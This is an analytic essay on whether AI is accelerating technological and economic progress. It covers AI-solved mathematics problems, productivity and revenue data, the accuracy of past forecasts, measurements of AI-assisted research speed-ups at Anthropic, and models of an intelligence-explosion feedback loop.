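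The list includes the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's model Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers.

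A count of this kind can't keep rising, even if AI systems keep improving. At most 68 of the 100 problems are still open, and at 64 a year they would run out within 13 months. The total would then level off because no problems were left, and anyone who looked only at the count would see an S-curve with an inflection point.

Some of the problems might also have been solved soon without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written, without AI, a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that other mathematicians are still checking. Such a coincidence could plausibly explain one solution, but not 32 in half a year. It is harder to say how much the solutions have advanced mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Mathematicians will need months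 to learn what the 17 million lines contain.

The evidence from other fields is more mixed. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared rates of discovery before and after January 2026. It made the comparison in August, before most of the mathematical results.

| Series | Earlier pace | Pace in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
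| Security flaws disclosed in cURL, which transfers data | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws disclosed in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics papers | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Playing strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | No clear change |

In the first half of 2026, one database recorded 45 percent more security flaws disclosed by researchers than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more exploited by attackers. METR saw no clear acceleration in seven data series on the efficiency of algorithms, from chess to training image classifiers. It suggests the difference could be because people spent far more on the search for security flaws, AI systems are worse at some kinds of problem, or companies are keeping their best algorithms secret.

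Poor records may also make change appear to speed up. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems posed by Paul Erdős went from open to solved on an online list between January 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier, but nobody had updated the list. Anyone who dated the solutions by the updates would see a burst of discoveries that never happened.

### From test scores to paid work

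Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a proof. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers messier work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

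This is a 16-fold rise in 13 months, or about four doublings. The improvement is very fast, but it takes at least three measurements to show acceleration, and these are only two. The score can double only once more, to 83 percent, because the scale ends at 100. The index, like the list of open problems, will therefore level off whether or not AI progress does.

Revenue has no such ceiling. In the spring of 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Todd pointed out that the apparent acceleration could instead reflect Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

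Growth of a total accelerates whenever a faster-growing component overtakes a slower one. Suppose one company has revenue of 100 and triples it every year, while another has 10 and multiplies it by ten. Their combined revenue goes from 110 to 400, 1,900 and 12,700, so its annual growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold and then 6.7-fold, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Hanson's account of economic history as a sum of four exponentials works the same way.

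### Small effects on output and profits

A technological explosion should eventually show up in economic statistics. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that building data centres had added about 0.3 percent of GDP. The figure is small because companies import most of the equipment. Including the stock market boom, which lets shareholders spend more, raises it to 0.6 percent.

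These figures measure extra spending, not whether AI makes anyone more productive. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, finding small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on jobs. They attribute a recent rise in productivity growth mostly to causes older than generative AI. Adoption was growing rapidly, but most companies used AI lightly or not at all.

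In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 37 percent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, close to the 39 percent in its 2025 survey. This is weaker evidence than it seems that AI's effect has stopped growing, because the share can stay flat while the effect grows within the companies that report one. Also, if all the companies in an industry cut their costs equally, competition pushes prices down and the benefit goes to customers instead of profits. But customers' gains should appear in productivity statistics, and so far little has.

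A slow start can be a poor guide to a technology's later economic effect. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, notes that a productivity boom driven by information technology was already under way when Krugman wrote. The boom temporarily interrupted a stagnation that had begun in the 1970s. A technology can therefore raise growth for some years without ending a longer slowdown, as Korotayev's theory would require.

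### How abilities can outrun their effects

Rapid gains in ability and small economic effects are compatible, for several reasons.

AI's overall effect is limited partly by how little people use it. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that people used AI in 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. If AI had made each of those tasks a fifth cheaper, and all tasks cost the same, the total saving would have been 1.1 percent. A better model would raise the saving per task, but the total would stay small until people used AI for more tasks.

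New technologies spread slowly when companies have to change how they work to use them. Hanson's blog post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (Overcoming Bias) compares AI to earlier general purpose technologies (GPTs). Steam, electricity and personal computers took decades to have wide effects because companies had to reorganise their processes and acquire complementary equipment. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten) defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He estimates that the equivalent gap for personal computers was about 20 years, and gives a 25 percent chance that the gap for AI will be less than three years and a 50 percent chance that it will be less than ten.

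Bottlenecks can hold back even a company that uses AI for everything it can. If thinking takes up a share s of a project's time and AI makes it k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − s + s/k)

With s at 0.5 and k at 10, the factor is 1.8, and even infinitely fast thinking would raise it only to 2. The Korea Times cites the Manhattan Project as a historical example. The scientists at Los Alamos accounted for 4 percent of the project's cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. These figures measure cost rather than time, and the bomb could not have been built without the scientists, but more scientists alone could not have produced it much sooner.

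Rising demand can also absorb the gain. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. In a 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job* (2026), he said he was wrong because faster reading makes scans cheaper, so hospitals order more of them, and because radiologists do much more than read scans. By the time of the interview, US regulators had approved about 100 AI systems for interpreting scans.

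Finally, even a fast-growing new sector adds little to total growth at first, because it starts small. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, less than a thousandth of world output. Suppose that an AI sector one-thousandth the size of the rest of the economy triples every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent a year. The whole economy then grows by 3.2 percent in the first year, 3.6 in the second, 4.7 in the third, 7.8 in the fourth and 16 in the fifth. For the first three years, an economist would have trouble distinguishing this from an ordinary upswing. Nobody knows whether an AI sector could keep tripling, and the early figures would look much the same whether or not it could.

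Several of the theories predict such a delay. Under Bentley and O'Brien's definition of a tipping point, the effects can appear long after the disturbance. LePoire suggests that society's capacity to absorb technology may limit acceleration, and Heylighen expects institutions to fall behind fast technical change. In Hanson's model, a new growth mode exists for some time before it dominates output. Kurzweil's law is the hardest to reconcile with a long delay, because it describes a single rate of progress for technology as a whole.

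### Twenty-one tipping points, eleven years later

An old forecast can show whether people usually misjudge a technology's abilities or its spread. The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) surveyed executives and experts in information technology about when 21 "tipping points" would occur, and received 816 responses. It defined a tipping point as the moment a technology enters the mainstream, a much looser standard than self-reinforcing feedback with a threshold. The average expected date was 2026 or earlier for 20 of the 21.

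| Tipping point | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people have unlimited free storage | 2018 | No. Google ended unlimited free photo storage in 2021 |
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 2021 | Arguably in 2011, at a San Francisco hospital pharmacy |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 2023 | No |
| First tax collected through a blockchain | 2023 | Arguably in 2018, when Ohio let companies pay in bitcoin |
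| 90% of people use smartphones | 2023 | No |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 2024 | No. About three-quarters were online in 2025 |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 2024 | No |
| More trips by car sharing than in private cars | 2025 | No |
| 10% of cars on US roads are driverless | 2026 | No. This would be nearly 30 million cars |
| First city of over 50,000 people without traffic lights | 2026 | Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, already had none |
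| First AI machine on a company's board | 2026 | Arguably in 2014, at a Hong Kong investment firm |

The results depend on the type of forecast. Twelve of the 20 items required large-scale use, such as smartphones for 90 percent of people or a trillion connected sensors, and none came true by the expected date. The other eight required only a first example. Five of these arguably happened, four of them before the survey. Denmark, for instance, had replaced its traditional census with government registers in 1981, which might count as the first census from "big-data sources". The fifth, Ohio's acceptance of bitcoin, ended in 2019.

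The respondents' confidence was a poor guide to what happened. They were surest about internet-connected clothes, which 91 percent expected a tenth of people to be wearing by 2025, and least sure about an AI on a board of directors. The World Economic Forum's *Have we reached a tipping point for technology?*, an article presenting the survey, highlighted driverless cars and implantable phones as striking examples of what the next decade would bring, but neither arrived on the predicted scale.

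The council made the dates too early by leaving everyone who answered "never" out of the averages. If 60 people expect an event in 2022 and 40 think it will never happen, the published date is 2022. But this can't explain the whole error, since more than 80 percent of all respondents expected 11 of the items to happen by 2025.

The respondents overestimated how fast known technologies would spread and did not foresee the most important new one. The survey's two items about AI at work were an AI with a seat on a board and the automation of 30 percent of company audits. It included nothing like a program that writes software, holds a conversation or proves theorems.

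### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities, by contrast, have mostly been too low. In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) underestimated it the most. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

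| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
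| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last forecast, from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, was 28 years out. Less than two years later, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize.

"Almost everyone" is too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers another group, whose median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. They expected 40 percent on FrontierMath, already higher than Todd's forecast for 2026, and the result was 40.7. Their largest error was again an underestimate. They expected 62 percent on Cybench, a test of computer security skills, and the result was 82.

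How fast change appears to be also depends on what is measured. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade. He finds, from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, that it can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark trends implied. Progress in mathematics and programming may exaggerate how fast AI is improving at everything else, because both offer the same quick, clear feedback as benchmarks.

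Todd also found that forecasts of AI's economic effects held up well. Like most forecasters, he had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The commentator Richard Hanania similarly argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that the prediction that AI would improve very fast came true, but the prediction that it would transform the world has not come true yet. The 2015 survey fits this pattern, as its respondents did worst at predicting how widely people would use technologies. But it covered different technologies over a longer period, so it can't show that AI will spread just as slowly.

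### What each theory has to explain

Kurzweil's theory has the most trouble explaining the economic figures. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, technology should now be advancing almost six times as fast as when he wrote in 2001. Productivity growth has not increased nearly that much. His supporters need to show that the statistics miss most of the progress, or name another broad measure that has kept pace.

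Falling research productivity and weak economic effects fit Korotayev's view that a slowdown began in the 1970s, but the 16-fold jump over the record pace in mathematics does not. The jump also came before the new acceleration that he and the Grinins expect after the 2030s. He can reply that one field is not the whole of society, but that reply is testable only if he says how many fields must speed up before the slowdown is over.

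Modis can reasonably treat the 2026 results as consequences of the 2023 AI milestone, but a reliable treatment for ageing in the 2030s would be much harder to explain that way.

Heylighen's theory predicts that ideas spread faster as friction falls. Any company with an internet connection can use the latest AI models, yet most use them little. His argument that institutions adapt slowly may account for this, but it also implies that humanity's integration into one system depends on the slowest part. Kauffman's equation for new inventions fits a sudden burst after a long quiet period, but it would have fitted a longer quiet period just as well. Chaisson's measure would register the energy used by the new data centres but not the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

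Hanson's theory can be tested more clearly, because a new growth mode has to appear in total output. A sector that starts very small can go unnoticed in the statistics for a few years, but not while it grows to rival the rest of the economy.

The theory of an intelligence explosion doesn't require large economic effects at this stage, since the feedback its supporters describe could run inside a few companies first. METR's finding on algorithms is harder for them to explain. If AI systems were already speeding up software improvement, public records of algorithmic efficiency should be among the first places to show it, unless the companies are keeping the gains to themselves.

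## Can automated AI research drive the change alone?

If supporters of an intelligence explosion are right, one feedback loop inside a few AI companies could be enough to transform the world. Korotayev, Heylighen, Hanson and Kauffman instead describe feedback that runs through populations, markets and the whole stock of inventions. In 2026, researchers began to measure the loop inside the companies directly. AI already makes AI research noticeably faster, but it is much less clear whether this speed-up can sustain itself or how much it depends on chips and money from outside.

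### How much AI helps a researcher

Randomized experiments are the most reliable way to measure how much AI helps. METR ran one with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025. Their tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In a second trial, METR (2026) randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of more than 800 tasks that 57 programmers had listed beforehand. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial and 4 percent less for the newcomers, but both margins of error include zero.

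By then the design had stopped working well, because between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers admitted holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the true benefit was probably larger than measured.

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, about how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart much faster than usual, but the chart may hardly matter to the project. The median reported gain was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. On one wording, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5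 times by March 2027.

Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. METR's staff, who knew how badly programmers had misjudged AI's help in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

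Thomas Kwa of METR started from output instead of opinions. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa assumed that research combines coding with other work, such as planning experiments, and that AI speeds up only the coding. In the simplest version of his model,

U = M^β

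where U is how many times as much research each person gets done, M is how many times as much code they produce, and β is the share of their time that coding used to take. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if coding can replace other work more easily or less easily than this version assumes.

The weak point is M. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa roughly estimates from the 2025 trial that AI uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same function, which would lower U to about 2. His central guess is 2.5, and some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

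Even if each researcher gets 2.5 times as much done, research doesn't become 2.5 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of research = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With labour at 2.8 and computing power unchanged, research runs 1.8 times as fast. Labour would have to reach 3.5 to double the speed.

### The doubled pace at Anthropic

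The most direct measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. The public version uses 37, according to Todd, and Anthropic's probably uses more. The underlying statistical model assigns each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores:

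expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model scores 50 percent when C equals D. Epoch AI can therefore compare models that took different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. Old benchmarks lose their value because scores level off near 100 percent. If a is 1, raising C − D from 4 to 5 improves the score only from 98.2 to 99.3 percent. Anthropic's best models are now so far above most benchmarks that their exact position is uncertain.

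Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five more points on the index correspond to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model can complete. Even a steady rise in points therefore means exponential growth in task length, and a steeper rise means faster doubling.

Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had probably doubled, but would not be surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

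Causes other than automated AI research mattered more in late 2025. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic as saying that its researchers had made the advances behind an earlier jump without significant help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an acceleration across the industry on three of four measures and attributed it to the arrival of reasoning models.

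If AI caused 80 percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7. By Greenblatt's formula, this requires each researcher to get 2.7 times as much done, which is close to what Kwa inferred from the amount of code. The agreement is mildly encouraging because the two estimates start from different data, but the formula's exponents are rough. Self-reports fit less well. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which by the same formula would make research almost four times as fast.

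The doubling estimate also calls for caution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is not real, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

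Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster. Development at Anthropic has likely accelerated, and AI probably contributed a good deal to that, but the 80 percent figure is an informed guess that readers can't verify.

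### A weak loop can also double the pace

Suppose AI first raises the pace of research from 1 to 2, and each new generation of models then adds g times as much as the last one added. An explosion requires this loop gain, g, to be above 1.

| Loop gain g | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Eventual pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.24 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.44 | 3.95 | 6 |
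| 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.31 | 5.64 | No limit |

All three loops double the pace at first, so METR's result is compatible with either an explosion or a single step up to a faster but steady rate, like Hanson's growth modes on a small scale.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam calculated in September 2026 that the feedback loop from automated AI research would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop has a gain of 1, the present gain is between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback would add only 11 to 25 percent to the direct effect of an improvement. Even with full automation, he expects diminishing returns at every step, with each gain in capability producing a smaller speed-up and each speed-up needing far more computing power and money.

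Chan and colleagues' central estimates for their r, which also has a threshold of 1, were between 1.2 and 1.9. The two quantities are not identical, but the estimates differ at least sixfold on a common scale, so neither side can claim to have measured the strength of the loop.

Naam's most concrete evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. Its models succeeded without help on 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At that rate, a day's project made up of 32 such steps would succeed less than 1 percent of the time if nobody corrected any mistakes. The longest research tasks that the models could complete 80 percent of the time took a person about 15 minutes. Benchmark trends implied that the same limit would be roughly four hours for one of OpenAI's models, though Naam concedes that the benchmark tasks differ from the research tasks.

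This is strong evidence that AI could not yet do research unaided, but weaker evidence about the size of the speed-up, since an assistant that needs frequent correction can still save a lot of time. METR likewise found that the acceleration at Anthropic came mainly from AI assisting people. Naam had also argued that there was no sign of faster progress yet, but METR's report has since weakened that point. He said he might be another forecaster who underestimated AI.

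The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion from research spending. According to Noah Smith's summary on Noahpinion, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Garicano and Imas also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

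But an intelligence explosion could still happen even if each advance takes more research than the last. Suppose each advance takes 1.5 times as much research as the previous one. If each advance also lets the same budget buy twice as much research, the next one takes 1.5/2, or 75 percent, as long. If it buys only 1.2 times as much, the next one takes 25 percent longer. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that this feedback could outweigh the diminishing returns once AI does the research. We can't tell from past spending whether it would, because people did nearly all the work for most of that period.

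### The comparison with mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI systems to advance AI research as they have advanced mathematics. Patel, quoted by Smith on Noahpinion, recalls that models in 2023 couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, while in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI systems succeeded through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and that many discoveries in AI research can be made the same way. In both mathematics and AI research, a computer can check the answers, so models can practise thousands of times.

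Patel also expects an enormous gain in labour. AI already works about ten times as fast as a person and can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times a normal working week. Each automated researcher would therefore do about 40 times as much as a person, though Patel puts the figure at roughly 50.

The rapid progress in mathematics is a good reason not to assume that AI will remain poor at research. But it doesn't show that research would then run 50 times as fast, because testing an idea in AI often requires training a model. If such experiments take up half of a project's time, even a 50-fold gain in thinking only about doubles its speed. Greenblatt's formula gives a larger speedup of 50^0.55, or nearly nine times, because it assumes that better thinking can partly replace computing power, for example through smaller and better-chosen experiments. Much of the dispute is about which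 of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

Adding more automated researchers may help less than making each one better. Naam reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that large groups of agents solve many problems faster but quickly reach diminishing returns on harder ones. This seriously weakens the case for expecting a society of agents to produce the decisive breakthroughs.

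The supply of training data could also slow the loop. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can invent mathematics problems, keep the ones whose answers check out, and train its successors on them. It can also practise a simulated game billions of times. But when work can be judged only after people use it, developers have to wait for data from real-world use, unless new methods let models learn from far fewer examples. The loop might therefore run quickly in programming and mathematics, then slow down in most other work.

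### Limits outside the laboratory

Some outside limits would only delay an explosion. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow the pace of improvement. Smith objects that halving the pace would just postpone an explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. In the growth equation A′ = kAʳ, halving the pace halves k but leaves the feedback exponent r unchanged, so every level of capability takes twice as long to reach.

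Rules could do more if they set a minimum time for each round. A compulsory six-month review of every new model would matter little when development takes two years, but it would take up most of each round once development took two weeks. By Ord's point about generation time, growth cannot become infinite while each round takes at least six months, though it could still be very fast. Developers everywhere would have to obey the rule. Vinge thought they would not, because any country that held back would expect another to go ahead. Smith is slightly more hopeful, and thinks frightened governments could slow development but not stop it completely.

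Public resistance could produce such rules. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine learning researchers, warned that political backlash will be stronger if researchers simply accept that AI will do much of their work. If fear of an explosion led to lasting restrictions, Jedlička's social singularity would arrive before the technological one.

Chips are a more fundamental limit because they can change r. In the earlier example of fully automated research, λ was 0.8, β was 0.5, and the exponent of A was 1.3. Suppose labour has a weight of only 55 percent, as in Greenblatt's formula, and experiments need as much computing power as before. The exponent is then 1 + 0.55 × 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.94, and software alone can't cause an explosion. If better software reduces the computing power needed for experiments at the same rate as it adds researchers,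 the exponent is 1.3 again. Chan and colleagues left open which assumption is closer to the truth.

With an exponent of 0.94, progress could still accelerate as long as the supply of chips kept growing. Kwa considers a case in which computing power grows eightfold in two years while each researcher becomes 3.5 times as productive, which would make research 5.1 times as fast. The extra labour contributes a factor of 2.0 and the extra chips a factor of 2.5, so chips would account for more than half of the acceleration.

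METR's finding about training compute is consistent with this. METR ruled out *faster growth* in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but steady growth still contributes, and automated AI researchers also need chips to run. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions sceptics who replied to METR that Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' capabilities.

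Computing power is tripling every year, by Kwa's figure. If each dollar buys 1.5 times as much of it every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, spending has to double annually to sustain that growth, reaching 32 times its current level after five years. Companies could pay for this only if customers and investors kept providing more money. They would also need new factories and power stations, built largely by people. The feedback would then pass through the whole economy, as it does in Roodman's model.

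*Iron Makes Iron* uses the term "weak recursion" for a technology that is a key input into its own production. Self-improvement in this sense is much older than AI, and it is the kind of feedback that the theories of growing complexity describe.

A limit on chips would therefore support those theories' account of the mechanism, but not necessarily their forecasts. An explosion that needed factories and customers could still multiply world output within decades, whereas Korotayev expects a long slowdown and Modis expects decline. Smith suggests why the economy might respond in many smaller jumps. Companies tend to adopt a technology when it becomes worthwhile for them, and their productivity then rises quickly before levelling off. Economists have found this pattern with electric power and computerised machinery. If AI's abilities rose smoothly, industries could likewise cross their own thresholds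 for adoption one after another.

### Measurements that would separate the two views

| Measurement | If one loop is enough | If the wider economy is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress when growth in computing power slows | Keeps rising | Falls back |
| Time between generations of models | Keeps shrinking | Stops shrinking at the time needed for training, chips or data |
| Research that still needs people | Shrinks to almost nothing | A small but essential part remains |
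| Order of events | AI research runs far ahead of output and energy use | Progress in AI waits for investment and power supply |

The first row would be the most informative. Spending can't double every year indefinitely, so growth in computing power will slow at some point. If AI research continued to accelerate for several years afterwards, the case for a self-sufficient loop would be very strong.

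Repeating METR's measurement would also help, but once would not be enough, because the gains in the table of loops bring the pace to 2.2 or 3.1 with a second generation of models, and METR's present margin of error runs from 1.5 to 2.8. By the fourth generation the pace is 2.25 or 5.64, a difference that even a rough measurement could detect. Evaluators would need the same access to several companies, because the lower industry-wide figure leaves open whether Anthropic is typical.

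AI's share of research is easier to track but easy to misread. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, under human supervision. Naam points out that the company reported no tasks that AI completed autonomously. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a result by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that shows why this matters. If people still have to do some sufficiently important part of inventing, growth stays steady however well machines do the rest. The last few percent of the work matter more than the first 90, because automating 90 percent with infinitely fast machines makes the whole only ten times as fast, while automating 99 percent makes it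 a hundred times as fast.

Much of the necessary information exists only inside AI companies. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that no AI company systematically reports how much of its research it has automated, how much computing power AI-directed experiments use, or how many improvements began as an AI system's idea. An experiment could provide some of it. For future surveys, METR has suggested taking AI tools away from randomly chosen participants for a month. If an AI company did this with whole research teams, or gave some of them last year's model, it would learn how much each generation of AI adds. But it would fall behind its rivals during the experiment, so regulators would probably have to pressure it to try.

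For the last row, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) proposed an unprecedented rise in world energy use as a sign that fast AI progress had begun to transform society. Forecasters in that pilot study considered the effects of AI progress becoming three times as fast. If progress stayed at that pace for years while energy use kept to its old trend, it would show that AI laboratories can advance much faster than the economy. A rise in energy use before or alongside the faster progress would be harder to interpret, because the extra energy could be either a result of better AI or what made it possible.
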